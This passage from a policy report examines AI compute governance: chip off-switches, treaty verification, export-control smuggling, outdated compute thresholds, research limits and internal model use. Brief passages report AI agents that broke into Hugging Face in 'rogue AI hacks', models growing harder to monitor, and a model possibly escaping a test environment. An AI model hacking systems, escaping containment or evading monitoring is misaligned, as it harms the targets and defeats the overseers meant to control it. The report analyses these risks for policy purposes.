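| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counters in chips, proof of what a training run did, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Training that starts only after several governments approve it cryptographically, limits inside chips on how many can work together |

Most enforcement methods that work now suit a domestic regulator dealing with companies that broadly cooperate. A treaty between rival states would need stronger evidence of compliance, and the methods that could provide it are mostly unfinished.

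One such method might be an off-switch. Each chip would have an allowance that ran down as it worked, and the chip would stop when it ran out unless it received a new signed licence. In a design by Petrie, thousands of small circuits across the chip would each check the licence, so an attacker couldn't defeat the system at a single point. Ten thousand of these circuits, with 40,000 transistors each, would use 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. Another scheme would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping it.

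Proof-of-training methods need less new hardware. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used between them. An inspector picks one interval, repeats that part of the training and checks that the result matches. This would require a computing cluster that both sides trust, and researchers haven't yet shown that the method is efficient and secure enough to rely on.

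Timing is a serious problem for the chip-based methods. Aarne and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, estimate that counters in chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Work that began now would take effect between 2032 and 2034. Ansari warns that chipmaking could become less concentrated over the same period, which would make it harder for governments to require the new designs.

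Nobody can make a chip completely secure against a state that owns it and has a specialised laboratory. Ansari argues that complete security isn't necessary. Companies will mostly comply if cheating costs more than obeying, and for states it may be enough that tampering leaves traces inspectors can find. Breaking into thousands of chips one at a time would also be impractical. A backdoor added in the factory would be more dangerous, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

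### The strictest proposal

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence in the near future. Their draft treaty relies on many of these methods:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Within 120 days, countries would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to a declared site. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.
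- Each country would give an international body a register of the chips in these clusters, including locations and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days.
- The body would need 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, and would have to approve the move. Broken chips would count as working ones until their owners destroyed them under supervision.
- Countries would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make violations harder to detect.

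Private companies could keep their large data centres and go on running existing models. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a monitored building and use it remotely.

The treaty would end frontier training as it exists today, because GPT-6 Astra's training is estimated at about 940 times the limit. Scher and colleagues accept that people would lose out on useful AI, the United States would give up its lead and sensitive information could leak. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these drawbacks. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller could reasonably find the treaty much too burdensome, even if it worked.

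The treaty might also be hard to enforce. Intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of 10,000 H100s, but the treaty covers clusters about 600 times smaller. It relies on governments to search for these in their own territory while foreign inspectors watch, and a government that wanted to cheat could search badly. To address this, Scher and colleagues add intelligence gathering, interviews and surprise inspections. Countries could also respond to open violations with sanctions or, in the worst case, disrupt the project directly.

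A domestic law needs far less than this. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), many methods for checking treaties would also work for domestic rules. A national regulator can also demand documents and enter buildings under its own country's law.

### Combining several imperfect checks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider how to enforce a wider range of rules, such as a duty to test a powerful model before releasing it widely. Inspectors would have to confirm that a developer had described its computing accurately and that it wasn't doing any more in secret. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to gather evidence:

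- Security features in the chips could keep protected records of their work.
- Devices on network cables could compare the data passing between chips with what the developer had declared.
- Power meters and other sensors could help inspectors estimate the total amount of computing, to see whether the declared jobs account for all of it.
- Employees could report violations.
- Inspectors could interview employees and look for inconsistencies.
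- Intelligence agencies could look for violations themselves.

Governments could start using informants, interviews and intelligence with little preparation, but nobody knows how well these would work. Technical checks might eventually be more reliable, though a determined state could probably get round them until engineers solve many remaining problems.

Enforcement can work without any single reliable method, because several weak checks can together make detection likely enough to deter cheating. In Gan's illustrative example of a two-country pause, a 32% chance of discovery in time was enough. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had only a 12% chance of detecting a violation in time, and worked independently, the chance that all three would miss it would be 0.88³, or 68%, leaving a 32% chance that at least one would detect it. In practice they wouldn't be fully independent,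 because a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

Better verification might also let governments relax some rules. The United States restricts chip sales to whole countries, which blocks harmless uses along with military ones. Baker and colleagues think companies might be able to sell more chips without weakening national security if governments could check how buyers used them.

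### Export controls as a real test

US export controls are the best real-world test of compute governance so far. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most useful for AI, and it updated the rules a year later. The controls target data-centre chips and exempt consumer products such as gaming chips.

Many restricted chips have reached China anyway. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces likely routes through university purchases and shipments through South-East Asia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, although two countries' trade records can also differ for innocent reasons.

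Other estimates are larger. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be enough power for about 1.2 million H100s in standard servers, or about 70% of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If so, Chinese developers have access to nearly twice the compute that Chinese companies openly own, which is about 5% of the world total. Belfield's earlier view, cited by Ansari, that diversion was "relatively small and insignificant" now looks wrong.

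Nvidia has also become less dismissive of chip smuggling. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. It was the first time he had acknowledged that advanced Nvidia chips were being smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

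In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. Some customers may have done so without Nvidia realising. Huang also said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and described Nvidia's new compliance jobs and a tool called Fleet Intelligence that helps detect smuggling. Senators were especially interested in Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Some people suspect Megaspeed of also smuggling chips into China, and Huang said Nvidia was still investigating.

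Developers can also get around chip export controls without smuggling, by renting chips abroad. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, complained of reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A rented chip never has to enter China, so a location check wouldn't detect this use. Checks on cloud customers' identities are much better suited to this loophole.

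Despite the leaks, the controls have probably slowed China's growth in computing power. Buyers wouldn't need to smuggle so many chips if they could easily get enough at home. Somala and Bye expect Huawei's chips to improve substantially by 2030, but think export controls will make it hard for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia. The controls have delayed China's AI capabilities less, partly because Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation).

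The controls may also have encouraged China to develop substitutes. China stockpiled chipmaking equipment and restricted its own exports of some raw materials, and a Chinese factory made an advanced 7-nanometre chip for Huawei's phones. Huawei has since brought forward parts of its plan for AI chips. But China was trying to make its own chips long before October 2022, so it might have done much of this anyway. In a model by Yoon and colleagues, which Ansari describes, very strict controls could backfire by speeding up a rival's innovation, while very loose ones let buyers keep evading them.

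For now, the substitutes fall far short of replacing the missing Nvidia chips, so China almost certainly has less AI compute than it would if Nvidia could sell there freely. The controls could still prove counterproductive if they eventually gave China a stronger chip industry than it would otherwise have built, but the evidence from 2026 doesn't suggest this has happened. Future policy is uncertain. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them more firmly, and expects policy to fall somewhere in between.

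Experience with export controls probably makes domestic rules look harder to enforce than they are. Smugglers can use companies in several countries and sell to buyers whose government wants the smuggling to succeed. A large American developer has offices that investigators can search, employees who might report violations and investors who would lose money if it broke the law. The smuggling of chips to China is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI or Google could hide a frontier training run from the US government.

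### Privacy, cost and abuse of power

Monitoring compute can reveal much about a company's plans, even if nobody reads its code. A register of where the most powerful chips are would also be valuable to spies. Inspections could make AI more dangerous if they helped a less careful developer steal a model. Baker and colleagues suggest tools that keep sensitive information confidential, and limit their proposals to computing that uses thousands of chips for months, which would spare almost all cloud customers. A limit of 16 H100s, as in Scher and colleagues' treaty, would affect many more companies and probably some universities.

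Using software to check chips' locations would cost almost nothing compared with the cost of a large data centre, but replacing existing chips with more secure ones could be extremely expensive. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, replacing a million chips would cost about $31 billion. Regulators can avoid most of that expense by adding monitoring equipment to existing data centres or waiting for owners to replace their chips anyway.

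An off-switch would give whoever controlled it a great deal of power. A government could use it to punish another country in an unrelated dispute, and an oppressive one could use a registry to cut critics off from computing. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Scher and colleagues defend controls differently, arguing that without them, one to ten people could end up in charge of a superintelligence, which would threaten freedom more than inspectors in data centres would. This argument would persuade only someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon.

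The off-switch could also cause displacement, because if foreign buyers feared that the US government might disable their chips, some would prefer Huawei's, which it can't monitor. Huawei may be able to supply many more chips by the time off-switches are ready, so governments would have to persuade other countries to accept the system, perhaps by sharing control over it.

Some measures would also face legal difficulties. EU privacy law could restrict the sharing of customer information with US authorities. If an American law forced owners to move their chips, the government might have to compensate them under the Fifth Amendment, which covers private property taken for public use. A president can issue an executive order quickly, but a successor can easily revoke it, as happened to Biden's, so a lasting system would probably need a law from Congress. Congress passed such a law for chemical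 weapons in 1998, requiring private companies to comply with the international ban that the United States had joined.

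## Compute thresholds when progress is fast

A regulator who can count chips still has to decide which training runs to scrutinise. Most frontier AI laws use a compute threshold, because a developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts but can't be sure what the finished model will be able to do. But as algorithms improve, a fixed threshold gradually stops identifying the dangerous models.

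### What the laws require

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026). President Biden's 2023 order set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. California and New York have since used the higher number, and the State Senate's text of New York's RAISE Act counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run.

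The state laws also exempt developers with revenue below $500 million from most duties. New York originally defined a large developer by its compute, but switched to California's revenue test and cut its maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois largely copied California's and New York's laws, except for its audits (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)).

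| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it, report incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Report to the federal government | None specified | October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, plus $500 million revenue for most duties | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report incidents | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
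| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California | Much as in California, plus yearly audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes and the amount of the EU's 3% fine in eleven days. The state fines are probably too small to deter such a company by themselves. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), only the attorney general can bring a case under the Illinois law, so victims of an accident can't use it to sue.

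The EU has gone furthest with enforcement. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their makers (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

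In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including whether these had affected Europe and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urged the EU to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The letter also complained that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

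California does not appear to have brought a public case under SB 53 yet. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face in July, the most serious incident since the law took effect. The EU's rules were broader but didn't work much faster. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post, according to the Chinese news outlet Yicai (2026).

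### How a threshold goes out of date

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁶ / 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, in two years. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model with a ninth of the compute, and the state laws would not cover the model.

Threefold is at the slow end of recent estimates. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites work that puts the yearly fall anywhere from threefold to 60-fold. The range makes a large difference:

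| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after 1 year | Needed after 2 years | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

At the fastest rate of progress, a cluster of 16 H100s could reproduce the results of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about three weeks, two years from now, and no government could enforce a compute threshold. At the slowest rate, training a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would still require more compute than the American threshold for about two years.

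Thresholds also become too broad as cheaper compute lets more developers exceed them with models that are no longer remarkable. JD Supra reports a projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, warned that a threshold nobody could update might eventually cover routine development while missing small, efficient and dangerous models.

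Lawmakers can't fix both problems by changing the threshold, because it can serve two purposes that require opposite changes. To single out the most advanced models, it has to rise with the frontier. Training compute for the largest models grew about fivefold a year from 2010 to 2022, and at that pace a 10²⁶ threshold should become 2.5 × 10²⁷ after two years. But to keep covering a capability that is dangerous today, the threshold has to fall to 1.1 × 10²⁵ or lower in the same two years. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of more than 200.

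The largest developers are unlikely to escape a fixed compute threshold, because they use more compute for each new model. Developers a year or two behind can escape it by reproducing an old capability with less compute. By then governments should know more about how dangerous that capability is, but more people will have it.

### Why training compute is a weaker guide than it was

Developers increasingly improve models after the main training run. They can fine-tune a small model, reuse parts of an old one, or enlarge an existing model instead of starting again. Pistillo and Villalobos, whom Ansari cites, list these as ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a compute threshold. The American state laws close part of this gap by counting the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

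Their fourth method is harder to count because it uses no extra training compute. A model can do better at a hard task by reasoning for longer, or by producing many answers and choosing the best. Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the user runs enough inference. None of the EU, US or British thresholds that Ansari compares covers inference. Developers can also connect a modest model to tools and memory, which makes it a much better agent, or compress a model until it runs on a home computer.

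Using more inference instead of training is expensive for a company with a billion users, because it pays the extra cost for every answer, while a criminal who wants one working cyberattack pays it only once. Training thresholds are therefore better for predicting which models will become popular products than for predicting which ones could do serious harm even if only a few people used them.

Governments could regulate inference directly. Cloud companies already check some customers' identities, and developers monitor how people use their models. Ansari examined twenty such methods and found that fifteen rely on technology that large providers use today. They work against ordinary users when the company running the model cooperates, but none was adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove its built-in safeguards.

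Checking inference is more intrusive than checking training. A large training run is one long job for one known customer, while inference is a huge number of small requests. Reading them could expose people's medical questions or business plans. Rules for inference would also miss open-weight models running on private computers, so they can supplement a training threshold but can't replace it.

### Whether cheap models catch up

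Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that thresholds have a deeper problem, because models built on small budgets will eventually perform almost as well as the largest ones, however much the largest developers spend.

Their argument starts from loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lower is better, and in their main formula loss depends on training compute C:

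L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is error that no model can avoid, because human writing is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining avoidable error, so the first brings a large improvement and later ones bring less and less.

Suppose two developers each start with $1,000. One spends the same amount on every model, and the other spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit as chips get 1.4 times better a year and algorithms 2.8 times more efficient, so even the small developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. The leader's grows 14-fold. The paper's formula gives these gaps:

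| Years since they were level | Leader's budget | Small developer's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | $1,000 | 0.03 |

The gap is widest after about three years. It then narrows because the leader has already removed most of the avoidable error, while the small developer is still improving quickly.

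People who only want to run a model catch up even faster. At the slowest rate that Gundlach and colleagues considered, the price of inference falls by a factor of nine each year, so a fixed budget is soon enough to run a much larger model and eventually the best one available.

The data only partly fit the argument. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, the best model priced between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens (pieces of words) had come much closer to the best model at any price. But when Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their number of parameters, the gap seemed to stay constant or widen. They call that evidence inconclusive.

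Two models with a small gap in loss may also differ greatly in usefulness. Arithmetic makes up very little of human writing, so a model can get much better at it while its loss barely changes. Small differences also compound over long tasks. If one model gets each step right 98% of the time and another 95%, the first completes a 50-step task 36% of the time and the second only 8%. Gundlach and colleagues find that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks with more steps, and they accept that it might never disappear in direct competition, such as between attackers and defenders.

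The most doubtful assumption in 2026 is that models learn from a fixed body of human text. Developers now also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks and by using material that other models wrote. A model's skill at hacking or research may have no limit equivalent to the 1.7 floor. The paper acknowledges that its conclusions may not hold for such training.

It also gives both developers every improvement in algorithms at once, though large companies keep many of their methods secret. Some improvements work differently at small and large scale, according to other research by Gundlach cited in Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). A developer with $1,000 can't test those properly and may gain much less from them.

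So far, the newest capabilities have still appeared first at the largest developers. The open letter that Uuk describes named Anthropic's Mythos as the leading example of dangerous new hacking abilities, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The best open-weight models follow some months later, and they also come from well-funded companies with large clusters, not from anyone spending $1,000.

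Gundlach and colleagues are probably right that any particular capability eventually becomes cheap. They call the period when only large organisations have a capability a "governance window". A compute threshold is useful during that window because it covers the few companies that could use the capability to cause harm, and gives governments and defenders time to prepare for wider access.

### Losing the option to restrain AI

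*The Closing Window* examines whether governments could still stop dangerous AI development if they later decided to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the strict draft treaty, and treats that treaty as the plan to preserve. The paper lists fifteen developments that could make the treaty unworkable, in four groups: governments lose track of chips, thresholds stop working, someone builds a catastrophically dangerous model, or restraint becomes politically impossible.

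Some of these are reversible. A government can improve a weak inspection system or change its mind about admitting foreign inspectors. Barnett thinks others would be almost impossible to undo, including the discovery of more efficient algorithms and the training of a dangerous model.

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so a government that wants to contain the model has to watch many more computers once it exists. The parameters of the best open models fit into about one terabyte, the capacity of a cheap portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. Barnett points out that nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. Governments would therefore have to prevent anyone from training such a model.

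Nobody can say in advance when it will be too late to act, because there is no agreed measure of how many untracked chips are too many or which model could start automating research dangerously. Barnett concludes that governments should act early. The paper recommends steps that would not stop AI development today: tracking chips, keeping chip factories concentrated in a few countries, making developers report capabilities and incidents, and talking to China.

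This is a good argument for measures that have few downsides and keep options open. It's a weaker argument for measures that require large sacrifices, since "we may not recognise the last safe moment" is true at every date and so doesn't help a government decide how much to give up now. Some of Barnett's proposals also have drawbacks. Discouraging chip sales to small buyers would make tracking easier, but universities and start-ups would then have to rent from the same few cloud companies.

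### Limits on research

If algorithms keep improving, a limit on training compute has to keep falling until it covers ordinary computers. A strict limit could speed up that improvement, because developers who can't use more compute have a stronger reason to use what they have more efficiently. Scher therefore considers how governments could check compliance with limits on research itself.

Research is much harder to detect than a large training run. According to work by Barnett that Scher cites, about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to find out which of its discoveries were useful. There are also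 fairly few people who can advance frontier AI research, perhaps tens of thousands.

Scher lists 28 methods, most of which rely on people and paperwork. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as US financial regulators do. Those regulators have paid over $2 billion since 2010, giving each successful informant 10% to 30% of the penalties collected. Inspectors could work full-time inside AI companies, as they have in American nuclear power plants since 1978. An AI system could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. This would work only if inspectors could trust the system and be sure it was given all the code.

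Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its former level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the compute needed for a given capability would take much longer to fall tenfold. Starting from the threefold rate, it would take 21 years instead of two, and starting from the 60-fold rate, nearly six years. Even imperfect enforcement could therefore make a compute limit last much longer.

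However, the remaining research would be done by people willing to break the law, and probably by governments able to hide them. This kind of displacement is the most likely to make a rule counterproductive. AI systems that do research themselves would make the problem worse, because they are easier to copy and hide than scientists. But as Scher notes, people would object less to close surveillance of software than of human researchers.

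A domestic law could limit research at known companies without requiring a search for secret projects. Senator Josh Becker introduced such a bill, SB 27, in California on 7 December 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), it would limit the share of compute used for AI research, require minimum spending on safety and make developers wait before using new models in research. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) points out that the draft federal bill, which would override state laws for three years, could conflict with proposals like this one.

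### Choosing a better trigger

The simplest fix is to update the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can change it, and can also designate a model that falls below it. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year and recommend changes (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). But legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust the law's definition of a developer by regulation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), so a recommended change may have to wait for a new law. New York may be able to respond faster because a new office in its Department of Financial Services can write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

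Updating a compute threshold helps only if officials know whether to raise or lower it. A government worried about unknown dangers at the frontier should raise it over time, and one worried about the spread of a known danger should lower it. Lowering it repeatedly would bring more and more harmless models under regulation.

Capability tests avoid this by measuring the danger directly. A law could apply its strictest duties to any model that gives substantial help in making a biological weapon, however little compute its training took. But such tests are still poor. Barnett notes that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that it's hard to translate a score into a level of risk. A developer also has to train a model before testing it, which is too late if the main worry is that someone will steal the model. And if duties depend on the results, developers have a reason not to test thoroughly.

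Governments could instead place duties on companies. A company with a large research programme would then have to manage its risks, including those from models it uses only internally, whatever the size of its latest model. Better algorithms wouldn't make this trigger obsolete. The current laws do this only partly, because their revenue test narrows the compute test instead of replacing it.

Revenue is also an odd measure of danger. A laboratory that had raised $10 billion from investors but sold nothing could train a model far above 10²⁶ FLOP and still avoid most of SB 53's duties. Spending on research compute would be a better test, and closer to New York's original definition, but it would still miss a small company that built something dangerous cheaply. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day need further legislation (AGORA's *California SB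 53 September 2025* (2025)).

| Trigger | Can a developer know before training? | Becomes outdated as algorithms improve? | What it is most likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Yes | Efficient models and heavy use of inference |
| Tested capability | No | No, but tests need updating | Dangers nobody has learned to test for |
| Company's research spending | Yes | Slowly | Small developers and copies of released models |

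Because these triggers have different weaknesses, a combination should work better than any one alone. Duties on security and internal oversight could apply to every company that spends heavily on AI research. A compute threshold could determine which models need testing, and the test results could determine which models need stricter safeguards. Ansari similarly treats thresholds as a useful first screen but not a complete system.

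### Waiting or acting early

Lawmakers who act before they understand a technology may lock in bad rules, but if they wait, the harm may come first. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call this an "evidence dilemma". They see SB 53 as a partial solution, because it makes developers disclose their safety practices and incidents, which should help California write better rules later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also treats mandatory transparency as the right starting point when technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

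Fast progress is a strong reason not to write technical details into a statute. Biden's order set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023, and New York will begin enforcing the same threshold in January 2027. If efficiency improves only threefold a year between those dates, a capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 will need about 3 × 10²⁴ in 2027, below even the EU's threshold.

But fast progress isn't a good reason to wait for the technology to settle down, since there is no sign of when it will. Waiting also uses up the period when only a few companies have the newest capabilities, and an inspectorate takes years to build. The EU's 36 evaluators began work a year after the Act's duties took effect, and still spent their first months asking developers what had happened.

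How early a government acts should depend on how hard the rule and the harm are to undo. A duty to report incidents is easy to repeal if it proves useless, so a government loses little by adopting it early. A ban on a whole line of research could drive away scientists who never return, so it needs much stronger evidence. The same reasoning can favour drastic action if the danger is irreversible and close. Mowshowitz supports SB 27 for that reason, but would have opposed a similar bill a year earlier because it was too likely to be implemented badly or aggressively.

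## Work that stays inside the data centre

A law must specify when its duties begin as well as which models it covers. Public release is a convenient starting point because it is easy to observe. But a developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. If the main duties begin at release, the developer can postpone them by keeping its best model for its own staff. The law then does little to change what the developer builds and mostly reduces what outsiders know about it.

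### How a release rule could backfire

The most valuable use of an unreleased model is probably helping to build the next one. Agents running on the model write code, design experiments and produce training material for its successor, which then takes over that work. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months but needs eight months to satisfy a release rule. By the time the public gets a model, the developer has two newer ones, so a regulator who examined only released models would be two generations behind.

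The delay matters more if progress is speeding up. In Gan's race model, AI takes about 15 months of the 18-month takeoff period to get halfway up the capability scale and only three to cover the rest. Gan also assumes that three quarters of the danger comes in those last three months. A law that applied to each model three months after the developer began using it could miss most of that danger.

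As long as nobody steals the model, delaying its release usually reduces fraud, hacking and help with weapons, because criminals can't use it. The remaining dangers can start inside the company. For example, a model might escape from a test environment, or a few executives might gain abilities that nobody else knows about. The delay also keeps outside researchers from finding faults and deprives defenders of a useful tool. A release rule is therefore likely to be counterproductive only if most of the danger comes from the developer's own use and the rule makes the developer hold models back longer than it otherwise would.

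Paperwork alone is unlikely to make a large developer hold back a better model, because a few days' delay could cost as much in lost sales as a year's compliance. A developer has more reason to hold a model back if it can't meet a standard the rule sets. The same is true if the model is so good at research that the developer would rather use its chips for that than for customers, but then it might hold the model back even without a rule.

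### Why developers have held models back

Developers have delayed or restricted several well-known models, though seldom because of a law:

| Model | What happened | Main reason | Did a legal rule cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu's ERNIE Bot | Release waited about six months in 2023 | China's security assessment | Yes |
| Google's Bard, in the EU | Release came about four months late in 2023 | Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator | Largely |
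| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | No general release in April 2026 | Hacking ability | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Government asked for a limited release in June 2026 | Security concerns | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Development slowed in August 2026 | Possible critical hacking ability | No |

Baidu's case comes closest to the mechanism, since the company could keep improving its model before the public could use it. But ERNIE Bot was an early chatbot, and there is no sign that Baidu used the time to build anything dangerous.

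The American delays had other causes. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because the model could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI released the model publicly in July, according to Defense One (2026), so the restriction lasted about five weeks at most.

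Security and commercial reasons can be hard to separate. When OpenAI slowed Astra, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both companies were preparing to go public, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that the disagreement could put their releases on different schedules. A company about to go public has commercial reasons both to release a strong model early and to avoid a disaster, and outsiders can't tell how much each influenced its decision.

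None of these American cases shows a developer keeping a model in-house to escape a legal duty. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since a company with that motive would be unlikely to admit it. The American laws are also new and undemanding, so developers have had little reason to avoid them. A law that required a licence before release would be a much better test.

A government can also cut off outside users' access to a model after its release. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed a ban that led Anthropic to suspend access to some of its models. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the administration to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said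 the ban set a precedent against using American models for defensive research, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

Many of these critics were customers who wanted their tools back, but their objection is serious. A ban meant to prevent hacking would be counterproductive in the strict sense if it hindered people repairing software more than people attacking it. Anthropic has since released newer models for general use, and nobody has measured how the suspension affected the number of successful attacks.

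### Which laws reach internal use

Lawyers disagree about how far the EU AI Act applies to models that a developer never releases. The Act covers companies that place a model on the European market or put an AI system into service, and it defines "putting into service" to include a company's own use in the EU. But it exempts systems built solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Its preamble also excludes models used only for a company's internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect anyone's rights.

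Pistillo, whose work Ansari cites, reads these exceptions narrowly and concludes that the Act generally applies to internal use. On that reading, a model that does much of the research behind a company's next product is essential to the product, so the company owes the same duties as if it had released the model. On the opposite reading, designing a new model is research and development, which the Act exempts. It also isn't clear that the Act's phrase "own use" in the EU would cover a model that OpenAI used only in its American offices and data centres.

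The Act does give the European Commission some early warning. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the compute threshold or learning that it will, which may be well before release. That helps only if the developer intends to sell the model in Europe. Ansari adds that nobody has worked out in detail how the Act's duties would apply to a model's everyday use inside a company.

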